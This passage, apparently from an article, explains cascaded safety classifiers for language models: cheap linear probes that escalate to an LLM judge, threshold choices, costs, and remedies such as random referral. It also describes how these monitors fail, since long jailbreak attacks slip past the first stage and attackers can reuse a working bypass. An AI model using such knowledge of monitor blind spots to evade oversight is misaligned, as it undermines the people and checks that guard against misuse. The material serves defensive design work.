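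They therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which they estimate needs about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion operations per token. The final system used about an eighth as much compute as the first cascade and a fortieth as much as using one large classifier for everything.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. The probe works well as a first stage, but it would have been unusable if it had refused everything it flagged.

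The system averages the judge's score with the probe's, giving the probe slightly more weight, because the two tend to make different errors. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the combination let fewer attacks through than either one alone. Averaging makes sense when the judge is a fallible classifier like the probe, but if the judge is the reference rule, its verdicts are correct by definition, so any verdict that averaging changes becomes wrong.

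Kramár and colleagues gave their cascade two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and has Gemini 2.5 Flash classify anything in between. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so almost all of the expense comes from the prompts that Gemini classifies.

With about 8 percent of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt did better than Flash alone. The error bars are wide, though, and those for most of the settings overlap. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe handled the additional prompts better than Flash did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive judge, gave worse results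 than Flash at every level of spending.

Letting the first stage block prompts when it is confident saves money, but the judge can't correct its false blocks. Builders who worry about wrongful refusals can remove the upper threshold and send every flagged prompt to the judge.

### Misses that never reach the judge

The main weakness of all three designs is that they can miss a violation that the first stage rates as harmless. In the Gemini cascade, such a violation scores below the lower threshold, so the system allows it without sending it to Flash. Improving the judge can't help, and widening the middle group helps only with violations that score just below the threshold, not with the confident misses that Sandoval and Topcu found.

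A change in the inputs can put a whole class of violations in this position. The attention probe that missed 88 percent of long attacks would have kept most of them from reaching any judge placed after it, even though Flash on its own missed only about 6 percent. Kramár and colleagues' cascade avoids this problem because its probe scores short windows of text, but another unfamiliar kind of input may defeat that design too.

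The judge's records contain only what the first stage passed on, so an operator who calculates recall from them leaves out the violations the first stage missed. If the first stage begins to miss more violations, the judge receives fewer, and misuse may appear to be falling.

One remedy is to add a second first-stage classifier that works differently and escalate whatever either flags. Two classifiers that each flag 90 percent of violations will together flag 99 percent if their misses are independent, but only 90 percent if they miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe and a text classifier should therefore make a better pair than two text classifiers trained on the same labels.

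The other remedy is random referral, in which the system also sends the judge a small random share of the inputs that the first stage would allow. Every input then has some chance of reaching the judge, however safe it looks. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, and its first stage allows 945,000 of them. If the system refers 0.5 percent of those, the judge receives about 4,700 exchanges a day on top of the 55,000 it already examines.

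Like any small audit, random referral is a weak test for rare violations. In 30 days, this service would refer about 142,000 exchanges. Even if none turned out to be a violation, the first stage could be missing 20 violations a day. The judge will also raise false alarms, and at a rate of 0.5 percent, people would have to check about 700 flagged exchanges each month. Referring a larger share of unfamiliar inputs, such as very long prompts or a newly supported language, makes sense because the first stage is more likely to fail on them.

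Referral works much better against someone who has found a reliable way past the first stage and uses it heavily. At a referral rate of 0.5 percent, the judge has a 22 percent chance of receiving at least one of 50 such exchanges, but a 99 percent chance of receiving at least one of 1,000. The system should make a fresh random choice each time, because if the choice depended on the text, an attacker could keep reusing a message that the system never refers.

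The judge must also recognise violations in the exchanges referred to it, and a jailbreak that fools the first stage may fool the judge too. People should therefore read some of the exchanges that the judge allows.
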